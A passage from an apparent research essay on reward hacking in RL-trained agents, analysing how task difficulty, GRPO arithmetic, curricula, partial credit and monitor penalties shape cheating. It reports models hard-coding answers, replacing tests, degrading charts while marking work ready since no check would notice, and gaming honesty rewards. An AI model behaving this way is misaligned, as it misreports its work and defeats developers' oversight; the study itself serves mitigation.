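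Honest success was impossible with or without the pressure, so a change in the pass rate cannot explain the increase in violations. The violation rate also varied between tasks that were equally impossible. Under pressure, the three open-weight models broke the rule in 98 percent of runs on the software release and 52 percent on the customer list.

Persistence may increase violations partly by giving models more opportunities to break the rules. On a separate set of optimization problems, the same pressure raised the three open-weight models' tool calls from 12.8 to 32.5 per run. If their tool calls rose by the same factor on the rule-breaking tasks, a constant chance of violation per call would raise their violation rate from 38.9 to 71 percent, close to the observed 68.8 percent. GPT-5.6-luna's rise from zero is harder to explain this way.

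The pressure also raised the share of runs in which agents submitted a valid solution to the optimization problems, from 60.0 to 78.9 percent. A developer who trains for results therefore has a reason to encourage persistence, and outcome-based reinforcement learning could produce it even if the training data contained no rule-breaking. Persistence would then lead to violations only in deployment, on tasks that the agent cannot finish within the rules.

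Lee and colleagues point to an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face while trying to solve security tasks in an evaluation. The benchmark included tasks that no model had solved. The researchers do not claim that those agents' persistence, which came from training, is the same as the persistence they induced with prompts in their experiment.

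### Agents that respond to credit

If agents respond to expected credit, they should cheat less when cheating would earn less, even if nothing else about the task changes. In August 2026, researchers studying why models game tasks tested this by changing the evidence DeepSeek v4 Pro had about how its work would be graded.

One experiment used the faulty test that requires a prime-number function to reject 7. The model had to pass six tests, including this one, and could read the script that calculated its score. In one version, it scored 1 for passing all six tests and 0 otherwise, so hard-coding the wrong answer raised its score from 0 to 1. In the other, the score was the share of tests passed, so hard-coding raised it only from 5/6 to 1. DeepSeek v4 Pro hard-coded the answer more than ten times as often under all-or-nothing scoring. This scoring led to more hard-coding whether or not the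 prompt explicitly forbade special-casing the tests.

This is the best evidence so far that a finished model responds to the gain itself. The task, the instructions and the chance of passing every test honestly were the same in both versions, so none of the other explanations predicts a difference.

However, the model's rate of hard-coding did not closely follow the gain from it. When the researchers varied the amount of partial credit, hard-coding did not increase as honest work earned less, and if anything it fell. A model that maximized its expected score would have hard-coded more. DeepSeek v4 Pro seems to distinguish complete failure from partial success but respond little to the amount of partial credit. The researchers also suggest that it may treat all-or-nothing scoring as unfair, or a small number of tests as a sign of a trap.

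Another experiment used a task near the edge of most models' ability, which they complete about one time in three. The model had to make a set of charts load in under 150 milliseconds, or leave its code as a draft if it couldn't. The automatic test of speed and appearance was switched off. In one run, DeepSeek v4 Pro met the time limit by spoiling the charts' colours, reasoned that no check would catch this, and marked the work as ready. Such runs were rare (2 in 77), so the researchers restarted this one many times from just before the decision. When they added a notice that the test was running again, the cheating disappeared. A notice that the test was still switched off had little effect, so the reminder alone did not explain the change.

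Credit cannot explain all of DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour on this task. When timings were unreliable, the model often concluded that its code was probably fast enough. From one such point, it marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 continuations. When told that the test was running again, it did so in 55 of 57. It seemed willing to rely on the test's result, so it wasn't trying to evade the test. In another variation, the model was told that its work would be deleted and that it need do nothing more, yet it often kept improving the code, as did Gemini 3.5 Flash. Persistence explains this better than credit, because there was no credit left to earn.

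### What a clean test would hold fixed

A test of difficulty should change the chance of honest success and as little else as possible. For example, researchers could hide a subtler bug in a repository of the same size, so that the fix takes no more steps. They would need to measure each model's rate of honest success in a copy of the environment where the violation is impossible. Otherwise, agents that cheat when they are failing would make that rate look too high.

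Researchers should then count violations per opportunity to break the rule, as well as per run. If the harder tasks still produce longer conversations, researchers should add text to the easier ones to match their length. When Gamage replaced the extra descriptions of cloud tools with neutral descriptions of similar length, 62 percent of their effect disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers who use filler may therefore underestimate how much a hard task's own material distracts an agent. Repeating the rule just before each opportunity would control for forgetting more directly.

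The agent must also be able to obey the constraint at every level of difficulty, if only by stopping. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) counts a justified refusal of an impossible task as a success. Such an exit can greatly change the results. When the August researchers let DeepSeek v4 Pro ask the user a question, its hard-coding rate on the prime-number task fell from 12.2 to 0.4 percent. The exit and any pressure to finish must therefore be the same on easy and hard tasks. Lee and colleagues found that the standard software running their agents included instructions to keep working, even in the condition without added pressure.

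Task failures and constraint violations need separate scores. The strictest measure in *CCTU* counts a success only when a model solves the task without breaking any constraint. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 24.7 percent of the simplest tasks and 10.0 percent of the most complex, but this measure alone cannot show how much of the drop came from broken constraints.

The most informative control would be to vary the credit for tampering at each level of difficulty. In one version of every task, tampering with the tests would earn full credit. In the other, the tampered tests would still pass, but the agent would know that its score came from the original tests. Exposure, forgetting, mistakes and a drive to see the tests pass would raise violations equally in both versions. If violations rose more steeply with difficulty when tampering earned credit, that would show that the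 agent was responding to credit. If the tasks ranged from ones the agent always solves to ones it never solves, the gap between the two versions would also show whether that response peaks near the limit of the agent's ability or keeps growing beyond it.

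## How task difficulty changes what training reinforces

If training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the reward (premise 4), how strongly one update favours a violation depends on the reward gained by violating, how often the agent already breaks the constraint, and what the other rollouts in the group earned.

### The expected push towards violating

Let v be the share of rollouts on a task that break the constraint, and write v = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function from the examination model and θ is a number that training can raise or lower. If the compliant pass rate p and the gain g stay fixed, the average reward is p + vg. A small increase in θ raises v at a rate of v(1 − v), so it raises the average reward at a rate of

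v(1 − v)g

This is the expected push on θ in plain reinforcement learning, and it is positive wherever violating the constraint gains anything. It is about 25 times stronger when v, the share of rollouts that violate the constraint, is 50% than when it is 1%, so violations spread slowly at first and then quickly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

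GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward. In large groups, the push becomes

v(1 − v)g / √(P(1 − P))

where P is the raw pass rate. The denominator is small when nearly all rollouts get the same reward, so the division magnifies the push most on very hard and very easy tasks. With small groups the effect is weaker, because many groups have uniform rewards. The table uses the earlier examples (c = 2 for easing, q = 0.95 for bypassing) and groups of 16. It gives the push divided by v(1 − v) while violations are still rare.

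| Compliant pass rate | Easing, plain | Easing, GRPO | Bypassing, plain | Bypassing, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 0.27 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 3.66 |

For easing violations, GRPO moves the peak push from a pass rate of 27 percent to about 17 percent, further from the 50 percent given in premise 2. For bypassing violations, the push is twice as large at a pass rate of 5 percent as at 50 percent under the plain update, and more than three times as large under GRPO. If a curriculum gives each task training time in proportion to its learning signal, the total push towards bypassing peaks at a pass rate of about 25 percent.

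### One cheat in a group of sixteen

Suppose the agent attempts an unfixable bug 16 times. One rollout deletes the failing tests and passes, for a reward of 1, and the other 15 fail and get 0. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the cheating rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 1/16)/0.242 = 3.87. Each failure gets −0.26.

On the borderline bug, one rollout again deletes the tests, but eight others fix the timing error and seven fail. The average is now 9/16 and the standard deviation is 0.496. The cheat and each honest success get an advantage of 0.88, while each failure gets −1.13.

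*Goldilocks RL* splits a GRPO update into two factors that explain the difference, the standard deviation and the contrast between passing and failing rollouts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the product of these factors gives the update exactly, even in small groups. Tampering accounts for all of the passing side of the contrast on the unfixable bug, but only one ninth of it on the borderline bug. Each rollout has a weight of one sixteenth in the update, so the push on θ is 0.242 for the unfixable bug and 0.055 for the borderline bug, or 4.4 times weaker.

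About half of that ratio comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, the cheat's advantage is 0.94 on the unfixable bug and 0.44 on the borderline one, a ratio of 2.1. But the division amplifies any rare success on a hard task, including one achieved without cheating. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

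Group size also affects how strongly training reinforces cheating. A lone cheat in a group of G rollouts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 7.9 for a group of 64. In a larger group, each rollout counts for less of the update, but the group is more likely to contain a cheat. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts about doubles the expected push toward cheating on an impossible task while cheating is rare, but hardly changes it on the borderline bug. In the training runs of *SimHack*, which used 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt, larger groups tended to reach onset sooner, where onset is the first step at which half of the rollouts hack. The paper attributes this to more rollouts making a rare hack easier to discover. The formula implies that the effect should be strongest on the hardest tasks.

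### How honest successes compete with the cheat

The cheat's advantage is positive in both groups. In the simple formula, honest successes weaken the push towards violating constraints but cannot reverse it, because the formula holds the agent's honest ability fixed. In a real training run that ability changes, which helps honest work in two ways.

The first is that p rises. The update that reinforces the cheat on the borderline bug also reinforces eight honest repairs. If those repairs become more common, the gain g = q − p shrinks. On the unfixable bug there is no honest repair to reinforce, so p stays at zero and g stays at its maximum.

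The second is that honest successes can take probability away from the cheat. Suppose the agent has three approaches to a bug: a sound method that always works, a faulty method that always fails, and tampering, which always works but is rare. Each approach has a score, and the agent chooses between them with probabilities that add up to one, so raising one score lowers the other probabilities. (This is the softmax rule that language models use to choose each word.) If the sound method has probability p and tampering is very rare, a plain policy-gradient update changes the logarithm of tampering's probability at a rate of

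p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

This is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. Under this rule, training moves the scores of common approaches the most. When the sound method is more common, its score rises and it takes probability from every other approach, including tampering. When the faulty method is more common, its score falls and part of the probability it loses goes to tampering.

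The boundary of one half assumes a single faulty method. If the failures are split evenly among three different mistakes, it drops to one quarter. Real agents have far more than three approaches, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the calculation shows that training can make a violation rarer even though it always earns the full reward. In this calculation, the change from more cheating to less also occurs within the range of pass rates that is most dangerous according to the original claim.

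### A planted word

An experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training, comes close to isolating this competition. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to write short texts that met up to nine formal requirements. One task was to write about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, with no commas or capital letters. The model also received a reward it wasn't told about whenever its text contained the word "silver".

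The hidden reward was added to the visible task reward, giving a combined reward of (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden, where w is a fixed weight. Including "silver" raised the reward by w on every task, as long as it did not break one of the requirements. This gain stayed roughly the same as the difficulty of the visible task changed, whereas the gain from tampering with tests is larger on harder tasks.

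| Visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement, or score nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Meet only the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| All requirements, scored by average | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven requirements, scored by average | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

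The word spread fastest when the visible task was out of reach and slowest when the model could still improve at it. Hacking pressure was therefore lowest at middle difficulty, the reverse of what the original claim predicts. Competition from the visible task delayed the hack but did not prevent it. All five runs reached 50 percent within the 100 training steps, although the slowest run hacked only partially.

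Prime Intellect calls this "competing gradients". The trainer learns little more from each rollout than whether it beat the group's average, and the more that result depends on the visible reward, the less it reflects the hidden one. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would produce the same effect. If all responses get the same visible score, only "silver" distinguishes them, and it receives the whole advantage. If their visible scores vary, the standard deviation is larger and the advantage of "silver" shrinks.

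Each set-up has only one figure, so the gap between 58 and 77 steps could be chance. The fast spread on trivial tasks also depends on the hidden reward being added to the task reward. Tampering gains nothing on a bug the agent always fixes, so the fast spread would not carry over to tampering. It would carry over to shortcuts that earn extra reward even on solved tasks, such as finishing sooner when the reward penalizes length.

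In a separate set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the hidden word varied. "Copper" appeared in 0.31 percent of stories before training and took 45 steps to reach half of them. "Midnight" started at 1.56 percent and took 18 steps, and "forgotten" started at 7.81 percent and took 11. "Tuesday" started at only 0.16 percent but was in 47.7 percent of stories by step 100. From "copper" to "midnight", a fivefold increase in starting frequency cut the time by a factor of 2.5. From "midnight" to "forgotten", another fivefold increase cut it by a factor of 1.6. The plain formula predicts a factor of more than four for each increase, and GRPO's version predicts a little over two, so GRPO's version is closer.

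The onset of hacking depends on more than how often a model hacks before training. *SimHack* found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Changing the learning rate also shifted the onset for the same starting model.

Prime Intellect also tested a constraint that the model earned no reward for obeying. A system message told it not to write about metals or metallic colours. Use of "silver" rose sharply from step 41 with this ban and from step 64 without it. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the rise began at steps 53 and 66 respectively. Prime Intellect tentatively suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, which would raise the starting v in the formula. These models are very small, and larger ones obeyed explicit bans on reading answer files much better. But a ban that training does not reward can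 reduce violations only by lowering their starting rate, and here the ban seems to have raised it.

Another rule in the visible score forbade words containing the letter "v", including "silver". Breaking the rule lowered the visible score, yet the rule sped up the hack. Many ordinary words contain a "v", and Prime Intellect argues that the visible reward became so hard to improve that it competed little with the hidden one.

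### Coding problems the model solves more or less often

The most realistic test of difficulty during training comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems using GRPO with groups of 16. In the prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real tests, so a wrong solution could earn full reward. They did not tell the model about this loophole or forbid its use.

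The experiment used three training sets of 992 problems each. Before training, the model succeeded on 20 percent of attempts on the hard set, 38 percent on the medium set and 49 percent on the easy set. Each set had ten training runs with different random seeds, and a run counted as hacking once responses that used the loophole outnumbered correct ones.

Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard set became hacking runs, compared with six of ten on the easy set. If difficulty made no difference, all four runs that avoided hacking would fall in the easy group about 4 percent of the time. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Models trained on the easy set scored about 4 percentage points higher on a shared set of test problems with the loophole closed.

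Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether hacking was only slower to start. Hacking and performance barely changed. Some runs on the easier problems therefore seem to have settled permanently on solving problems without hacking, whereas Prime Intellect's experiment found only a delay. The 70-step difference in onset is less certain, because when the model solves more problems, hacks must become more common before they outnumber correct answers.

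The experiment by Wong and colleagues shows that training at the edge of the model's ability led to less reward hacking than training on tasks the model usually fails. They conclude that easier problems reduce reward hacking, but the model starts at 49 percent on their easier set, which places that set, on average, at the edge of its ability. The hard set's 20 percent is close to the 25 percent that *we need to rl less* recommends as a remedy for cheating.

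These are averages over many problems, so the easy set may mix problems the model always solves with ones it never does, leaving few that are borderline. The experiment also does not separate competition from temptation. At the starting pass rates, a reliable hack would gain about 0.8 on an average problem in the hard set and 0.5 in the easy set, so both the smaller gain and the greater number of honest successes predict less hacking on the easy set. Prime Intellect's experiment held the gain roughly constant, but used an artificial hack and a much smaller model. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that competition matters in addition to the gain.

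Competition from honest solutions does not always prevent hacking. When hacking broke out in the standard set-up, the model was honestly solving about 35 percent of the problems, well above where it started. But a working hack still gained about 0.65, and hacking spread faster than honest ability improved.

Wong and colleagues also measured the advantage of early hacks directly. When they gave partial credit for each test passed, so that failed attempts earned some reward, the first 50 hacks received a smaller average advantage than under all-or-nothing scoring. Hacking ended up about as common and became dominant slightly later, though the delay was not statistically significant. These results support the arithmetic of the 16-rollout example but suggest that a smaller advantage alone does little to stop a hack that keeps working.

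Khalifa and colleagues found a related pattern in their arithmetic puzzles. In two of the models they trained, cheating began around the time the true success rate stopped improving, and in two others it began as that rate fell. This would fit the idea that models turn to cheating when solving puzzles honestly can't earn them any more reward. Cheating could also have caused the stall or decline, since a model that cheats on more puzzles solves fewer of them honestly.

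### Loopholes that take more work

If training reinforces hacking when the hack is easier to learn than the task, then making the loophole harder to exploit should favor honest solutions, just as making the task easier should. An experiment by Wang and colleagues tests this prediction. They planted disguised answers in mathematics problems and increased the arithmetic needed to recover the answers while keeping the problems the same. The extra arithmetic delayed the hack but never prevented it.

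Disguising the answer makes early attempts to use it succeed less often, which weakens the pressure to use it and gives the model more time to improve at solving the task honestly. But training can also teach the model to decode the answer, and three steps of arithmetic are far easier to learn than competition mathematics. Once the model can do them, q is close to 1 again, and the success rate of honest attempts has to catch up. The extra work of decoding seems likely to protect the task only if the loophole stays hard to use after practice, or if honest attempts become reliable first.

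This experiment trained with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others but, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide the difference by the standard deviation. Training can therefore favor a loophole even without the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted answers in only about a quarter of the training problems, all from a collection of olympiad questions. The model still learned to use the planted answers despite its honest successes on the other problems, presumably because it could recognise a planted answer and change its behaviour accordingly. Competition from honest successes may therefore protect an agent mainly on the tasks where those successes occur. Training an agent on many fixable bugs would not necessarily stop it from tampering when it meets one it cannot fix.

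### How far a rewarded cheat spreads

Rewarding a model for cheating on one task can also make it more likely to cheat on others. *SimHack* fits a model of these influences to real training runs and ranks prompts by how much reinforcing a hack on each one increases hacking on the rest. The most influential hacks were not the most common. In one of its two environments, the model could pass by satisfying only the example tests in the prompt. Wrong solutions that happened to pass those tests were common at first and hard-coded answers were rare, but hard-coding came to dominate. A single hack on a hard task could therefore increase cheating on other tasks if it teaches a trick that works everywhere.

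Models may not learn to cheat when no single exploit works on every problem. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to produce reward hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of the solutions counted as hacks were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests missed. EleutherAI suspects that these models do not readily generalize a tendency to hack from one problem to another.

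Qwen3-4B hacked in every unmonitored run on Wong and colleagues' hard set, where one trick worked on all 992 problems. With 26 loopholes, each successful cheat reinforces a behavior that helps on only a fraction of the tasks, while honest programming skill helps on all of them. Premise 4 therefore needs another condition, because training makes a violation a habit only if it earns reward, already occurs in some rollouts, and keeps earning reward on later tasks.

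### Temptation and protection at the edge

The original claim infers the pressure to violate constraints only from what an agent gains by violating them. The agent does gain by tampering on the borderline bug, and six in ten runs on the easier coding set ended in hacking. But training can also reward honest repairs of that bug, and premise 4 applies to those repairs as much as to tampering. Tasks at the edge of an agent's ability can therefore encourage violations while also reinforcing the honest work that protects against them, whereas impossible tasks offer a larger gain from violating and no honest successes to reinforce.

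For bypassing violations, this makes it harder to defend the conclusion that edge-of-ability curricula "maximize" the conflict. Both the gain from a violation and the lack of competing compliant solutions suggest that the pressure is greatest on tasks beyond the edge. The weaker conclusion, that edge-of-ability tasks create more pressure than easy ones, still holds. None of these experiments with a real loophole trained a model on tasks it almost always solved, but by the formula, such tasks create almost no pressure because a violation gains almost nothing.

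Easing violations differ because the honest work and the violation occur in the same rollout. If an agent exceeds its search limit and then fixes the bug, the update reinforces both the violation and the fix. Improving the agent's ability does not reliably shrink the gain from violating, because it raises q as well as p. In the logistic example, the gain from exceeding the limit doubles from 0.23 to 0.46 as the agent's compliant pass rate rises from 5 percent to 27 percent. Further improvement then reduces the gain.

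Wong and colleagues found that a violation can persist alongside honest success. In one set of runs, they used perfect labels to exclude from training every response that passed only because it had replaced the tests. Hacking still became dominant in four of ten runs, because the remaining data included responses that both replaced the tests and solved the problem, and training kept reinforcing these. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post on LessWrong, describes a similar effect in simulations. When two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, training can exaggerate whichever one the model already favours.

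Honest success is therefore least certain to protect against violations of limits on searches, steps and time. Premise 2 is also closest to true for these limits. None of these training experiments used such a limit, so they did not test the version of the claim with the best theoretical support.

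## Curriculum choices that lower the pressure, and what they cost

Developers can most reliably stop an agent from tampering with tests by making tampering impossible. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, tighter file access and stronger checks removed most cheating without lowering the completion rate. Developers can't always do this in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. A developer could close only the easy loopholes, but EleutherAI lists how much that would help as an open question. While loopholes remain, the developer can still choose which tasks the agent trains on, when it trains on them and how much reward each outcome gets.

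### Tasks the agent can solve within the rules

Selecting tasks by compliant pass rate keeps the unfixable bug out of training but not the borderline one. The rate is most reliable when the developer measures it in a sealed copy of the environment, where breaking the rule is impossible, but this requires extra rollouts.

A task can be solvable even if its measured success rate is zero. An agent that honestly solves a task in 2 percent of attempts will fail 64 attempts in a row 27 percent of the time. A developer who drops every task with no successes therefore loses some very hard but solvable ones, and those are the tasks on which Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that training extended what a model could do.

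The developer can tell the two apart by running a known solution under the same limits as the agent. For the timing error, this means confirming that the official repair passes the original tests. For a task with a limit of ten searches, it means finding a solution that needs no more than ten. This takes time from an expert or a stronger model.

Anthropic found that environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them during the freeze for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators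 to confirm that every security challenge is solvable in principle, since agents whose target is offline often look for other ways to finish.

### Tasks the agent usually solves

A developer can add tasks that produce more honest successes, which compete with cheating. The main evidence is that four of ten runs on the easier coding set never turned to hacking. Wong and colleagues found that easier sets also reduced hacking when a monitor penalized it, and then tried the idea in two other environments. In one, a model answered patients' questions and earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts.

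The researchers combined easier tasks with a more sensitive monitor and other improvements. In the medical environment, this reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy, and each change contributed. The results for the biographies were less clear. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the easier tasks made hacking slightly worse. An invented detail raises the score whoever the biography is about, so an easier subject may do little to help honest writing score as well.

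Easy tasks provide less learning signal. If the model solves a task 95 percent of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group pass 44 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Easy tasks also do little to extend what the model can solve, and the protection they give against constraint violations may not carry over to tasks the model rarely solves honestly.

A pass rate of about 75 percent seems a better choice than 95 percent. At 75 percent, the variance of the reward is still three quarters of its peak, and the honest method is common enough to take probability away from tampering in the three-approach calculation.

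### When the easy tasks come

Many curricula move from easy tasks to harder ones. In *SimHack*, this order led to hacking sooner than many alternatives did. *SimHack* suggests that it leaves the hard problems, where honest solutions compete least with hacks, until late in training.

Their data come from 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs cover 33 training recipes, which differ in task order, group size, learning rate and other settings. In 305 runs, the environment has the same loophole as Wong and colleagues' coding environment, and in the other 20 the model can pass by memorising the examples in the prompt. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers built a simulator that predicts when hacking will become dominant under a new recipe without running it.

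For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do neither, without modeling the network's weights. The starting values come from sampling the model before training, 1,024 times per problem in the main environment.

1. The simulator takes the problems that the curriculum schedules for this step and draws a random outcome for each rollout.
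2. It scores each outcome against the others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. It uses the scores to shift the log-odds of solving and of hacking on every problem, including problems outside the batch.

The shift has an additive part, which introduces new changes, and a multiplicative part, which strengthens or weakens changes that have already built up. The simulator gives each problem a short list of numbers for how it influences others and another for how it responds, because learning a separate effect for every pair would take too many parameters. The researchers fit these numbers to a few real runs, then simulate each new recipe 100 times to get a distribution of onset steps.

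After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight recipes on the larger one. Its average error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent when predicting from five real runs of the same recipe. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because hacking never became dominant and the researchers record the last step as the onset in such runs. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent, so the simulator's error is still about half as large. The simulator also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

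To find a safer curriculum, the researchers designed task orders by hand and used the simulator to pick four. They compared these in real training with a random order and three simple rules: easy problems first, hack-prone problems first, and hack-prone problems last. On average, models trained on the four selected orders went 96.6 percent more steps before hacking became dominant. Up to that point, their rate of correct, unhacked code was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

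Reordering drops no tasks, so it sacrifices little learning. The simulator's ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours and a full run of the larger model takes about 49, so the simulator saves compute once it replaces about three full runs. But the average improvement is measured partly against an order that seems bound to do badly, the one that puts hack-prone problems first. Reordering also only delays hacking, which helps a developer who watches for it and stops training in time.

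These results fit those of Wong and colleagues if the developer spreads easy tasks across the whole run, so that honest successes are still common when the hard tasks begin.

Larger groups of rollouts make hacking start earlier, so a developer can also delay it by using smaller ones. But small groups miss rare honest solutions as well as rare hacks. If the model solves a task in 1 percent of attempts, a group of 16 contains a solution only about a third as often as a group of 64. Large groups therefore make most sense on hard tasks with no known loophole.

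### Splitting hard tasks into parts

An agent that has traced the timing error but not fixed it earns nothing under an all-or-nothing reward. Rewarding its progress would reduce what it gains by tampering. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, developed a way to reward partial progress in mathematics. They gave a language model the reference solution to a hard problem and had it write four questions of increasing difficulty, each with a checkable answer, ending with the original problem. In half of the rollouts, the model being trained answered all four in order, and in the other half it saw only the original problem.

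On seven mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 30.9 percent with plain GRPO to 35.0 percent, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 36.4 to 38.3 percent.

Partial credit can create its own shortcut, because a model could collect credit for later parts after getting an earlier one wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore count only the unbroken run of correct answers from the start, so a model that gets the first, second and fourth parts right earns credit for two. Without this rule, the average on five of the benchmarks fell from 44.2 to 41.9 percent.

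Most of the gain came from showing the model the parts. Grading only the final answer still produced a five-benchmark average of 43.9 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for plain GRPO. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without adding new graders for the agent to exploit.

The method needs a reference solution for every problem, although a weak model can do the splitting. It also made the average response about 50 percent longer. An ambiguous part can prevent all later parts from earning credit.

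None of these problems had a planted loophole, so the effect on cheating has to be inferred. In the earlier group of 16 with a single cheat on the unfixable bug, the cheat's advantage was 3.87 because the other 15 rollouts scored zero. If partial credit gives five of them 0.25, five 0.5 and five 0.75, the cheat's advantage drops to 2.0. This works only if the trainer adds the credit into one score. Jiang and colleagues compare rollouts separately on each part, so a lone cheat on the last part would keep an advantage of 3.87, provided its earlier answers were correct. Even with a single score, the effect may be modest, since partial credit did little to reduce hacking in Wong and colleagues' coding environment.

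### Paying for an honest report of failure

An agent that cannot fix a bug could say so. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a written rule that models should report contradictory tests and prefer honest failure to dishonest success. But a rule alone doesn't change the rewards, so tampering is still rewarded more than reporting.

Rewarding reports on every task would create a different problem, because the reward for a report would have to exceed 0.95 to make reporting better than tampering that works 95 percent of the time. The agent would then get more reward by giving up on any task it solves less than 95 percent of the time, including the borderline bug.

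To get around this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 system, tasks that it had deliberately made partly or entirely impossible. It rewarded the model for admitting what it could not do, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Some coding tasks lacked network access or hardware they needed. In other tasks, the developers disabled the agent's tools or removed an image that the user's question was about.

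The trained model deceived users much less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. On coding tasks with an obstacle, 17 percent of its responses were deceptive, compared with 47 percent for o3. With broken browsing tools the rates were 11 and 61 percent, and with missing images they were 9 and 87 percent. The models also differ in other ways, so this training may not account for the whole gap. The tests also resemble the training tasks. On the impossible software tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time, which suggests that a model that learns to admit a tool is missing won't always refuse to game a contradictory test.

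Training a model to recognise its limits does not have to reduce its ability to solve problems. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. They first sampled five answers to each problem to see whether the model could solve it, then rewarded decisions that matched the results. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept about 100 percent of their problem-solving ability on average. Models given supervised training on the solve-or-hand-off labels alone kept only a third of their ability in mathematics and a fifth in science.

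Yang and colleagues also used these decisions to choose training examples near or beyond the model's ability. If the labels came from honest attempts, a developer could use such predictions to select tasks before the agent had a chance to cheat on them. The labels would need regular updating because they describe the model as it was before training.

A model can also learn to game a reward for honesty. While training Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic noticed the model adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to satisfy such a reward. Because of this and other signs of reward hacking, the company discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

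A more basic risk is that the agent reports solvable tasks as impossible. Suppose it earns 1 for solving a task or correctly reporting an impossible one, earns nothing for a false report, and can't tell the two kinds of task apart. If it solves 20 percent of the solvable tasks it attempts, then reporting every task earns more than attempting every task when more than one in six is impossible. Developers therefore need either enough solvable tasks that look equally hard or a penalty for false reports.

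*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a forum post, proposes rewarding a different kind of report, in which the agent says that the task can be cheated. An accepted report would earn more than a pass, say 1.1 instead of 1, so reporting the loophole would be the best choice whatever the agent's ability. On the borderline bug, for example, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average and tampering earns 1. As evidence, the agent would submit two nearly identical solutions that should both fail, one of which passes because it uses the hack. The developer could then repair the loophole. The post describes the idea as untested and acknowledges that it might improve models' hacking skills. The scheme would also need judges to check each report, and it wouldn't help with rules like a search limit, where there is no hidden flaw to report.

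### Why a penalty can fail on hard tasks

A developer who can detect violations can subtract a penalty for each one. The size of the penalty needed depends on how much reward the agent could have earned without a violation. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time and errs at random, which leaves the model no pattern to exploit. In their coding environment, passing the tests earned 3, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag from the monitor subtracted 3.

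A cheating solution earned 3.5 and lost 3 in nine cases out of ten, for an average of 0.8. At the point where hacking usually began, the model was solving about 35 percent of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or about 1.25, which is more than cheating earned. This monitor matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher initial accuracy.

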